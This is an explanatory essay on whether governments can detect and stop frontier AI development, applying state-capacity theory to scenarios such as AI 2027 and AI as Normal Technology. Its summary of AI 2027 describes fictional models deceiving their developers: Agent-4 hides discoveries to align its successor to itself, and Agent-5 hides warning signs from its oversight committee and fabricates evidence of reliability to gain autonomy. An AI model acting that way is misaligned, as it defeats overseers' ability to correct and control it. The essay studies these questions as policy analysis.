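# What AI scenarios assume about governments' ability to see and stop frontier AI development

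## What is state capacity over frontier AI, and why do scenarios depend on it?

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out a task, such as collecting a tax, taking a census or inspecting a factory. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies' work to build them. State capacity over frontier AI is a government's ability to learn what a handful of companies are building, judge whether it is dangerous, and make those companies change what they are doing if it is.

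Since 2024, researchers and writers have published several detailed accounts of how advanced AI might develop over the coming years or decades. Readers have argued mostly about how fast the technology will improve and whether it will turn on its makers. But the accounts also differ in how governments respond, and their endings depend a good deal on that response. In some, officials learn of a danger too late, or see it but continue because a rival country is close behind. In others, governments and the rest of society cope.

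### The technology in brief

A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer feeds the model text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. This process is called a training run, and a large one can last months. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them gets the product without doing the research.

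Compute is the chips and computing power that companies use to train and run AI. It is easier for officials to monitor than weights, because the chips fill buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city, while the weights fit on a few storage drives.

Companies also use models in their own work before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, which is called internal deployment. Engineers may spend months writing code with a model that outsiders can only guess exists. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online essay about one of the scenarios, supports limiting the gap between the models that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, can use and the models available to everyone else. One reason it gives is that people outside the companies would then understand AI better. Because of this gap, public releases give a government a poor picture of what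 exists today.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers cannot simply read a model's goals from its weights, so they infer those goals largely from its behavior. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo explained three more terms to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI scenarios. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI) a deliberately vague term for AI that can do a wide range of tasks, much as one person can. Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and faster and cheaper. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. Kokotajlo thought this was already starting,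 though no company had fully automated its research, and he said nobody knows how much it would speed up the work. If research sped up greatly, a year's worth of progress might arrive in less time than a legislature needs to pass a bill.

### What social scientists mean by state capacity

The idea of state capacity owes a lot to the sociologist Michael Mann, who distinguished two kinds of state power in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded, but only if they are within reach. A modern tax office can't do this, but it can assess income at source for almost everyone in the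 country.

Later writers on state capacity usually have tax collection in mind. Dincecco and Wang, in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, draw on Mann and describe it as the state's ability to achieve its policy goals. Savoia and Sen, in *Measurement and evolution of state capacity*, follow the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson in defining it as the state's institutional capability to carry out policies that benefit households and firms.

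In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. He sets aside whether its goals are good. A government with high capacity in this sense might still decide to use it to race toward superintelligence.

Mann also argued that capitalist democracies are strong in infrastructural power and weak in despotic power. In his view, they are strong toward individuals and weaker groups but weak toward dominant ones, at least compared with most historical states. Mann was generalizing about the capitalist class in 1984, and he offered no measurement that would apply to a software company. Still, the leading AI developers may be a dominant group, since they are rich and employ many of the people who understand the technology best. A state that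 can tax every wage in the country may find it much harder to order one of these companies to stop developing frontier AI.

### Visibility, expertise, speed and will

State capacity over frontier AI has at least four parts, each with some counterpart in the older literature. A single grade for a government would hide where it is likely to fail.

Visibility is what a government can find out about models, training runs and incidents inside AI companies. It applies Mann's concept of infrastructural reach to data centers.

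Expertise is government officials' skill at judging what companies disclose. Fukuyama treats officials' education and professional training as a critical measure of capacity. For example, he says central banks in developing countries are far better run than they were before the Latin American debt crises of the 1980s, partly because their staff are more professional.

Speed is how quickly a government can go from recognizing a problem to issuing a binding rule or order. It depends partly on what the government built before the problem arose. In the model in *The origins of state capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009), a government's past investments in legal and fiscal capacity limit the policies it can choose today. By analogy, a country that has never set up an office for inspecting AI companies will have trouble inspecting them next month, even if its leaders are alarmed.

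Will is the readiness to use an existing power despite political or economic harm. A story about whether a government stops a dangerous project has to include will, because the power to stop the project has no effect unless the government uses it. Will is kept apart from the other three because it is arguably a matter of politics rather than capacity. Fukuyama draws roughly this distinction for taxes, noting that the United States showed in the two World Wars that it could collect significantly more than it does in peacetime, so the peacetime level reflects a choice.

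A hypothetical case shows how the parts depend on one another. A company finishes training a model, and its engineers begin using it to write code. In the third week, a tester discovers that the model can break into an electricity grid's control systems in an afternoon without help. The company has not set a public release date, but hundreds of its staff can already use the model, and a thief could copy the weights.

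Suppose first that no law requires the company to report on unreleased models. Its executives tell nobody because they worry about competitors, and the government doesn't act because it doesn't know about the models.

Suppose the law does require a report, and the company sends two hundred pages of test results to an office with four employees, none of whom has ever trained a large model. In its covering letter, the company calls the risk manageable. The officials have no basis for disagreeing, so they file the report without acting on it.

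If the office had better staff, they would conclude within a week that the company should lock the model away, but they would have no authority to order it. A bill to grant that authority would take fourteen months, and by then the company would have trained two successors.

Finally, suppose the responsible minister has an emergency power that takes effect overnight. Her advisers tell her that a rival country is a few months behind and that the company's share price is holding up the stock market. She decides to wait for more evidence, so the model stays in use, as it did when the government didn't know it existed.

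A government that is fairly good at all four parts could still fail more often than it succeeds. If each part held in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold together in only about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This figure is only an illustration, because in practice the parts are not independent. Officials who can see a danger for themselves may be readier to act on it, and a reluctant minister can use experts' uncertainty as an excuse not to act. One part can also sometimes make up for a gap in another. For example, a whistleblower may give officials information that the law does not.

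### Why strength at one task says little about another

Fukuyama argues that state capacity varies by function, region and level of government. A state that is strong in other areas may therefore not be strong over AI. Fukuyama would ideally want a measure for every major agency, and he cites researchers who built such measures for more than 300 federal agencies in Brazil, where a national average would hide certain excellent agencies. He also criticizes a World Bank index that put China's government effectiveness in the 60th percentile in 2010, asking what such a figure could mean for a country whose agencies differ so much.

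A ministry could be excellent at building power plants and employ nobody who could begin to audit an AI training run. Building a plant takes land, money, permits and contractors, and anyone can see afterward whether it produces electricity. To audit a training run, inspectors need the company's records of data and code, access to the model itself, and enough skill to tell whether a reassuring test result means that the model lacks a dangerous ability or only that the test missed it. Specialists may disagree about the result.

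*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a newsletter essay by Friedman, applies the point to the United States and China and faults one scenario for assuming too much of both governments. He thinks China has considerable capacity to finance infrastructure, direct firms and allocate land and power, but is much less suited to independent auditing and truthful disclosure. He thinks the United States has stronger legal institutions and private technical expertise but is far less able to direct companies quickly. Friedman gives no data for this contrast, which is probably too neat. The general point holds even if he is wrong about one of the two countries.

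*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes an optimistic version of the same point. It argues that governments already regulate the factories that make Xanax, a controlled sedative, and that chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. This is persuasive about chips, and Friedman himself accepts that large data centers and advanced chip production are easier to observe than ordinary software development. But a government could have a nearly complete count of the country's AI chips and still not know what any of them had been used to train, let alone what the resulting model could do.

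Fukuyama cites the political scientist Joel Migdal's model, in which a government's ability to regulate depends on its own capacity relative to society's ability to organize itself. Two states with equal regulatory capacity can therefore get quite different results if the companies in one are better able to resist.

### The scenarios

An AI scenario narrates a possible future in order, sometimes month by month. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once someone works out in detail what carrying them out would involve, and he calls this test "scenario scrutiny." In comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he challenged the critic to write a full alternative scenario, and predicted trouble once it had to specify who builds the defensive tools and when. This level of detail is also useful for studying governments, because an author who narrates 2027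 month by month has to decide what officials know in June and what they do about it in July.

Five works matter most here, and not all of them are scenarios in the strict sense:

- *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecasts AGI by around 2027 and expects the US government to be drawn into running the project.
- *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, has AI companies automate their own research in 2027 and then follows two endings, in one of which misaligned AI kills everyone.
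- The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that policy should aim at resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.
- Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accepts most of that story for the sake of argument and disputes its ending, because he thinks defensive technology could spread fast enough to prevent a clean takeover.
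- The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) imagines that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The first two are fast takeover scenarios, or close to it, in which AI speeds up AI research within months and humans then lose control or barely keep it. *AI as Normal Technology* and Buterin's reply are counter-scenarios that describe a different course of events. Plan A offers a recommendation rather than a prediction, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the government follows that recommendation.

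Readers disagree about whether these works expect too much or too little of governments. A commenter on the forum post *AGI probably not 2027* accepted that *AI 2027* shows some incompetence in Washington but found its executive branch's foresight implausible, while admitting that anger over American tariffs might be clouding their judgment. A reader of Plan A asked for at least a list of the political assumptions it rests on. Slower forecasts also depend on a capable state. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later companion to the original essay, policymakers have to react nimbly to impacts that nobody can foresee, which sounds like a demanding standard of speed and expertise.

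Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but reading about a danger doesn't by itself enable officials to detect it inside a company.

Do the counter-scenarios assume effective oversight where the fast scenarios assume it is absent, and which assumption fits the record of 2025 and 2026? Useful evidence includes what companies had to report, who in government could check it, how long a binding rule took, and whether officials used the powers they already had. Outcomes alone cannot settle the question. Fukuyama rejects them as a measure of government quality because results in health or schooling depend on much besides the state, and the same is true of AI. A year without a catastrophe might reflect a company's restraint or luck, and a serious incident could happen under a watchful government.

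## What do governments know and do in the fast takeover stories?

In *AI 2027*, the US government learns about most of the dangerous models before the public does but still can't tell whether it should stop one. Among the fast takeover scenarios, this one probably describes in the most detail how officials behave. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of officials and executives, so the plot partly reflects what those participants expected governments to do. In the footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the five authors, give reasons for many of the political turns.

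The leading American developer in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional company that names its models Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and uses each one to help build the next. DeepCent, a Chinese rival backed by its government, is a few months behind.

### From a defense contract to a joint committee

In late 2025, Agent-1 knows enough to help terrorists design biological weapons. The government's involvement begins when OpenBrain assures officials that it has trained the model to refuse such requests. No official in the story tests this claim, and OpenBrain can't fully test it either.

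In late 2026, the Department of Defense starts hiring OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, though the department's procurement rules slow the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland aren't confident that such a partnership would start this way, and say they chose a specific type of contract to be concrete. The government later imposes most of its controls on OpenBrain by adding terms to this contract.

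OpenBrain trains Agent-2 in January 2027. Its safety team finds that the model, if it escaped, might be able to copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection. The company uses the model for research instead of releasing it. About 250 people know what it can do, not counting spies. Of these, 200 work for OpenBrain and 50 for the government. Only 5 of the 50 officials work at the US AI Safety Institute, the body whose job is to test models, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Another 15 work in the White House, and 10 each work in the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency.

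In February, OpenBrain voluntarily presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the institute, because the executive branch is more or less the only body that could stop the company, and might find out anyway. Kokotajlo and Lifland dismiss Congress and the courts in one line as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. They add that the White House can help the company by, for example, cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing down its competitors.

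The officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. It is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and the Defense Department considers this a critical advantage. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staffer writes a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. The president defers to advisers from the tech industry, who warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs," and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract.

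Chinese agents steal Agent-2's weights soon afterward. OpenBrain's own monitoring detects the theft, and its executives tell the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The president also authorizes retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage.

By May, the president and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3. They agree that AGI is probably close but disagree about what that means, so they focus on security. The defense contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months, and most employees do. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners and some people with suspect political views. It does the same to some AI safety sympathizers because they might become whistleblowers.

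The British government knows much less. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) before deploying them, but it defined deployment as external deployment. Agent-2 and Agent-3 stay inside the company, so under that definition OpenBrain doesn't have to share them. The European Union is also behind, because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there. This is one of the more believable parts of the plot, since it requires only a loosely worded agreement and no lie from the company.

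In July, OpenBrain's American competitors ask for immediate regulation to slow it down, but the president is already on OpenBrain's side. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3, only a week after outside evaluators receive it. The release goes ahead even though their preliminary results suggest that a modified version could help amateurs develop a biological weapon, and the government sees a significant chance that terrorists with the weights could destroy civilization. In the story, the model's safeguards hold up well as long as it runs on OpenBrain's servers, so public safety depends on the company's security five months after a theft.

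In August, the White House finally understands that AI systems now do most of the AI research. The president is used to flatterers who later betray him, and he worries that the models might be doing the same. He asks how alignment works, and OpenBrain assures him that its systems have passed extensive tests and are fully obedient. His officials tighten export controls on chips and order OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further. They also wiretap OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. They give the closest US intelligence allies, including Britain, limited access to some copies of Agent-3 to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China.

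The White House also prepares for emergencies. If America's lead is in danger, the administration could use the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to take weaker companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. The Pentagon draws up a plan to attack Chinese data centers. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes human control, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, though most officials would rather extend the American lead.

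In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. They want to shelve it and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. Nobody in the story takes the researchers' memo to the government. In October, a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*, and Congress sends subpoenas to administration officials, executives and members of the alignment team. US allies discover that Washington has been showing them obsolete models.

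The White House responds by expanding the defense contract again, this time to create an Oversight Committee of several government employees and OpenBrain's leaders. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after the company's employees protest. Officials then announce that OpenBrain was out of control but that the government has now established oversight.

### One committee, two endings

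The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the lead over China. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let the work continue at almost full speed.

The committee then votes 6–4, to continue in one ending and to slow down in the other. Its members have heard the same evidence and have the same powers in both endings, so only their choices differ at this point, and two changed votes would turn one ending into the other. Public pressure and the members' own fears about misalignment lead to the slowdown vote, which suggests that the leak did more than the committee's formal powers to stop the project.

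In the race ending, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By November, Agent-5 can predict what evidence would make the committee stop the project, and makes sure none appears. It also produces persuasive evidence of its reliability, and the committee gives it more autonomy. China's leader, who is behind and frightened of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the president shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

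In December, cabinet members and military leaders talk directly to Agent-5, and nearly everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. The government has never had better access to a model, but this doesn't help, because Agent-5 decides what the government sees. AI 2027 describes this as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first takes a modest step and locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. Only about ten people inside had been working on alignment, so this multiplies its expertise by five. The researchers question isolated copies of the model and catch them in contradictory lies. They work out that Agent-4 had been hiding its discoveries so that it could align the next model with itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and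 goes back to older models.

The president carries out a version of the August plan in November. He uses the Defense Production Act to more or less shut down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors, and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. This is the story's most dramatic use of state power, but in practice it is a negotiated merger that works only because the competitors' chief executives cooperate. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the executives file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their compute in return for places on the merged project for themselves and many of their staff. In their note on the August plan, they warn that it would be a huge political and legal nightmare if the executives resisted.

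The enlarged committee has five to ten tech executives and five to ten officials, including the president. It must approve any change to the rules that govern the models, and members can read each other's conversations with the models, so that nobody can secretly plot with a superintelligent adviser. Congress is not involved. During the 2028 election campaign, the vice president argues that Congress would be too slow to oversee the AI, and most voters accept this. Humans keep control of AI in this ending, but at most twenty people hold it. The authors say they don't recommend this ending as a roadmap and wouldn't endorse many of the choices in it.

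### What the government can't do for itself

The government in the story has plenty of coercive power. It can tap phones, demand security clearances and launch cyberattacks, and the president can see a new model whenever he asks for a briefing. It can also act quickly, and sets up the Oversight Committee in the same month as the leak. But judging by the main discoveries in the plot, it is bad at finding things out for itself.

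| Discovery | Who makes it | How the government learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 might survive and copy itself outside the company | OpenBrain's safety team | OpenBrain informs a small group of officials |
| Chinese agents have stolen Agent-2 | OpenBrain's monitoring | OpenBrain's executives tell the White House |
| A modified Agent-3-mini could help amateurs make a biological weapon | Outside evaluators who got the model from OpenBrain | The story doesn't specify |
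| A spy remains at OpenBrain | Government wiretaps | Directly |
| Agent-4 may be working against its developers | OpenBrain's researchers, with Agent-3's help | A leak to a newspaper, as far as the story shows |

The government makes only one of these discoveries itself, and it concerns a person rather than a model. Its security rules also make it harder for officials to learn about the models. In May, the government uses security clearances to force out employees who care about AI safety, because they might leak information. In October, the public and Congress learn about Agent-4 only because an insider tells them. If the government had wanted to know about misalignment, it would have protected those employees, or at least given them an official to call.

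The shortage of expertise is harder to judge. The president has to ask OpenBrain whether its own models are safe. A better-staffed institute might not have settled the matter, because the company's specialists couldn't prove in September that Agent-4 was misaligned. Yet in the slowdown ending, a few dozen additional researchers find the proof within weeks. If the story is right, the government could have hired those people in February, when AI became its second priority, for a tiny fraction of what it spends on weapons. The footnotes explain why Congress and the courts don't intervene, but not why 50 informed officials go eight months without seeking a second opinion, though the clearance rules may be part of the reason.

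The government also runs out of time. In January, Agent-2 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms about three times as fast as it could without AI. The multiplier is 10 by June and 50 by September. At the September rate, OpenBrain would make about eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress (2 × 50 = 100 months) in the two months that employees had to get their clearances. A procedure that is fast by the government's standards could still finish several generations of models too late.

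### Is this government weak?

Readers and authors disagree about how competent the government in the story is. In comments reproduced in *AI 121 Part 2 The OpenAI Files*, a roundup of AI news, Kokotajlo said that many readers, including several senior people at frontier AI companies, found it unrealistically competent. But one author replied in the discussion of *AGI probably not 2027* that the story depicts a bumbling government that lobbyists and chief executives capture and overwhelm. He considered this largely true even of the slowdown ending, and apologized that it hadn't come through in the text.

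The plot supports both readings, because the government is strong against some people and weak against others. It wiretaps individual employees and gets some of them fired. It takes compute from the trailing companies, although it has to offer their leaders jobs. But it mostly negotiates with OpenBrain. It puts its demands into a contract that the company signs, gives company leaders seats on the body that oversees them, and gives up on removing the chief executive when the staff object. The August order to restrict internet connections is an exception, but it protects OpenBrain's secrets without stopping its research. Mann's picture of capitalist democracies as weak mainly toward dominant groups fits this government fairly well.

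The government's knowledge also depends on OpenBrain's willingness to share information. OpenBrain tells officials about Agent-2 within weeks because it fears the White House and wants its help. A company that felt safer from the president, or expected him to react badly, might say much less. The skeptical executives may have had something like this in mind, though Kokotajlo's summary doesn't give their reasons. On this point the story is optimistic about governments, or at least about how candid companies will be with them.

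It is more pessimistic about what officials do with the information. They spend most of 2027 asking how to protect the models and use them against China, and much less time asking whether the models can be trusted. That failure is plausible in a government whose informed members come mainly from the White House and security agencies.

### When the state takes charge

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which he published ten months before *AI 2027*, expects much more from the state. He predicts that the national security establishment will start taking AI seriously as its power becomes obvious, much as governments did with Covid in early 2020, and that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He doesn't think this requires literal nationalization. The AI companies and big cloud providers might enter a joint venture with the government, or work for the Pentagon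 as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He argues that no startup can protect such a technology from Chinese spies, and that superintelligence will be too important to the military for the government to leave it to a startup.

By absorbing the researchers, Aschenbrenner's project would give the government visibility and expertise, the two things it most lacks in *AI 2027*. It would not necessarily give the government the will to slow down. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to keep a healthy lead over China, partly so that it can give up some of that lead for safety, but somebody would still have to decide when to do so, and the officials running the project would have staked their careers on its success. *AI 2027* makes a similar point about the people who decide Agent-4's fate, who stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

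In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, there is a merged national project with military-grade security and officials in its leadership by November 2027. Aschenbrenner predicts roughly the same arrangement at about the same time, but his government sets up a project because it anticipates superintelligence, while the government in *AI 2027* reaches that point after a theft, a leak and a public outcry.

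The idea of a state project has also appeared outside scenarios. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes. The commission advises Congress, so its recommendation shows interest in Washington but didn't commit anyone to act. *Safety Features* examines a single AGI project under direct US government control. It places full centralization at the extreme end of possible government control and mentions the Defense Production Act (DPA) as one possible route.

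*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up on the AI Futures Project's blog, changes the industry instead. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, each a month behind. This makes a halt harder in at least one respect, because if a committee attached to one company stopped that company, the two others could catch up within weeks. A reader identified two assumptions behind the new plot, that Agent-4 resists and that the US government acts competently. The follow-up therefore implies that trouble with the AIs can continue even when the government performs better.

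### Objections to the political plot

SE Gyges, whose critique comes up in the comments on *AGI probably not 2027*, reads *AI 2027* as something close to an OpenAI business plan. In the slowdown ending, the government closes the competitors of OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, and gives it their compute and staff. This would be extremely good for OpenAI if OpenBrain represents OpenAI. Another forum user replied that the companies might merge as partners, and that *AI 2027* devotes long passages to the danger of a small group seizing power. The reply is mostly right about the scenario's intent, since *AI 2027* disowns the ending as a recommendation. Gyges still has a point about incentives. A leading company that expected the government to use the DPA in its favor would have a reason to welcome "government control," so officials would be wise to ask who benefits from a proposed merger.

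Gyges also thinks the story underestimates how people would react to losing their jobs. OpenBrain releases a cheap replacement for office workers in July 2027, yet by autumn the political system works much as before. Gyges argues that if AI had displaced most white-collar workers, the world as we know it would have ended, and nobody could predict what the White House would do next. The other user answered that the four months from July to November are too short for widespread disorder. The story's figures are also milder than Gyges suggests. By October, AI does 25 percent of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has created some new ones, and unemployment has risen by only one percentage point over the year. These figures make the calm more plausible, but a sharper rise in unemployment could give politicians a reason to stop OpenBrain that is unrelated to misalignment.

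China's role is more contentious. Officials in the story cite China's progress almost every time they decide against slowing down. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, groups *AI 2027* with Aschenbrenner's essay as visions of AGI competition in anarchy, and calls the scenario a "speculative smorgasbord of national security concerns." Gyges worries about how such a story affects the people it describes. When the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Gyges took this as proof that the scenario had failed to make the White House take a pause seriously.

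Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that American policymakers had been thinking in terms of competition with China for over a decade before *AI 2027* appeared, so it was a considerable success that a vice president didn't immediately reject a pause. This seems fairer to the story, which didn't invent the rivalry. But Vance's answer is also close to the argument that wins the 6–4 vote in the race ending, and it depends on how far behind China really is, which his government would need to know. DeepCent is two months behind when the committee votes. With a gap of two years, the members who wanted to continue would have had a much weaker case.

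## What do the slower and defensive counter-scenarios expect of governments?

In *AI 2027*, humanity's survival depends on one committee's vote. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that safety should never depend on a single decision like that, and that most protection should come from the hospitals, software makers and regulators that deal with AI where people use it. They say little about how a government would stop a company's research, because they don't expect the research itself to cause the harm.

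### Regulating AI where people use it

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three activities. Developers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products. People and organizations then change how they work to use the products, which can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, so a sudden improvement in methods would not by itself cause sudden harm. Regulators would usually have time to react, and many already have the powers they need.

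In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, including those that use AI. Several state and federal bodies oversaw self-driving car companies fairly lightly, but any company could lose its license. Cruise deployed its cars aggressively, lost its license and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing the license was a big part of why Cruise fell behind.

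They treat misuse the same way. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the model lacks the context to distinguish them. They would therefore rely less on the model's refusals and more on spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would screen purchases of dangerous materials. They also expect organizations to catch most misaligned systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

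The essay therefore assumes that officials can manage with much less oversight of AI companies, because change is slow and many other institutions can help prevent a model from causing a disaster. It doesn't assume that officials oversee the companies effectively, but Narayanan and Kapoor do want some visibility into them, including transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems and legal protection for whistleblowers.

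"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges several ways its optimism could prove wrong. The rewards of AI might be so large that the usual remedies for reckless competition don't work. A careless company might be so big that it takes down civilization before it goes out of business. Adoption might be so fast that regulators arrive too late, though the paper reports no example of this in high-stakes work as of early 2025. It cites social media as a case in which regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. It also excludes military AI from its analysis, and so leaves out the users Buterin considers the main source of risk.

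Internal deployment is a more serious gap, because no counterpart of the Food and Drug Administration inspects AI research. If a developer lets a model run its research, it sets and grades its own safety tests. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is never deployed in a hospital or a bank, so the trouble starts before any of these regulators would encounter it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to become automated gradually, and they expect hardened infrastructure to protect society against misaligned systems too. If they are wrong about the pace, society would have to rely mostly on that infrastructure for protection.

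### What reducing uncertainty and building resilience would take

Narayanan and Kapoor begin the policy part of their essay with a dilemma. Concentrating AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence but would worsen the risks of monopoly, while spreading it widely would help ordinary defenders but might release something nobody can control. They don't expect experts to settle which danger is real. They also reject weighing policies by the estimated probability of catastrophe, because these estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

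One such policy is to gather more evidence. Researchers know very little about how criminals actually use AI, and the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover. Governments could fund better research, require monitoring of AI use and failures, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would change a decision. Officials would also count the information a policy produces as one of its benefits. That benefit could favor either open or closed models. Outsiders can study open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, but it may be easier to monitor how people use closed ones.

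The larger policy is resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures for it into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets
- building the ability to make policy, for example through technical expertise in government, research funding and international cooperation
- practical protections that help in any future, such as early warning systems, reports of adverse events and AI tools for defenders
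- measures that help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as open models and stronger competition

The last group also includes polycentric regulation, in which several regulators share the work and ideally compete. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assign each task to a named agency. In practice, the work would fall to legislatures, research funders and each industry's existing regulators, and someone would have to notice any tasks that none of them covered.

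They recommend pursuing the last group cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable for competition policy, which a government can reverse, but much less reassuring for open models, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

They oppose nonproliferation, policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licenses and bans on open-weight models. They argue that many organizations already know how to build capable models, that criminals can ignore licenses, and that monitoring data centers becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. They also think that successful nonproliferation could leave thousands of products relying on the same few models, so that one flaw could expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

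### Ordinary and extraordinary government

The writer Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts much of this account of the economy. In May 2026, he noted that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he takes seriously both recursive self-improvement and the possibility that the first country to reach it will gain a lasting advantage. He contrasts AI with cars, which changed the world but didn't turn themselves into weapons or viruses.

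Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect. He concludes that AI is an abnormal technology and therefore calls for "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products and services" when those are too dangerous. They point out that he doesn't specify the regulations.

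Thompson's position seems to require a more capable government than theirs does, at least in dealing with AI companies. Officials would have to recognize a dangerous product before its release, even when its developer had not. A ban on sales would also not cover internal deployment, where models would improve themselves. Without enough visibility and expertise, officials would ban the wrong products or ban the right ones too late.

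Narayanan and Kapoor describe three features that make a measure extraordinary, though it doesn't need all of them. It may be precautionary, restricting an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm. It may limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. And it may bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. Each feature raises the standard of justification. The president's seizure of compute from trailing companies in *AI 2027* has all three, because it anticipates a harm, falls on companies that didn't build Agent-4, and relies on executive power.

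Their case against such measures rests largely on the history of nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was helped by the fact that a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI, and think a rival state can match leading models within months. A government trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. It would face the same demands with the next powerful technology.

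The claim about bottlenecks is open to dispute, since a few large factories make the advanced AI chips. Narayanan and Kapoor consider export controls on chips a modest measure, but they think the controls gain little time, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. They also grant that voluntary testing before release could help by giving defenders longer to prepare.

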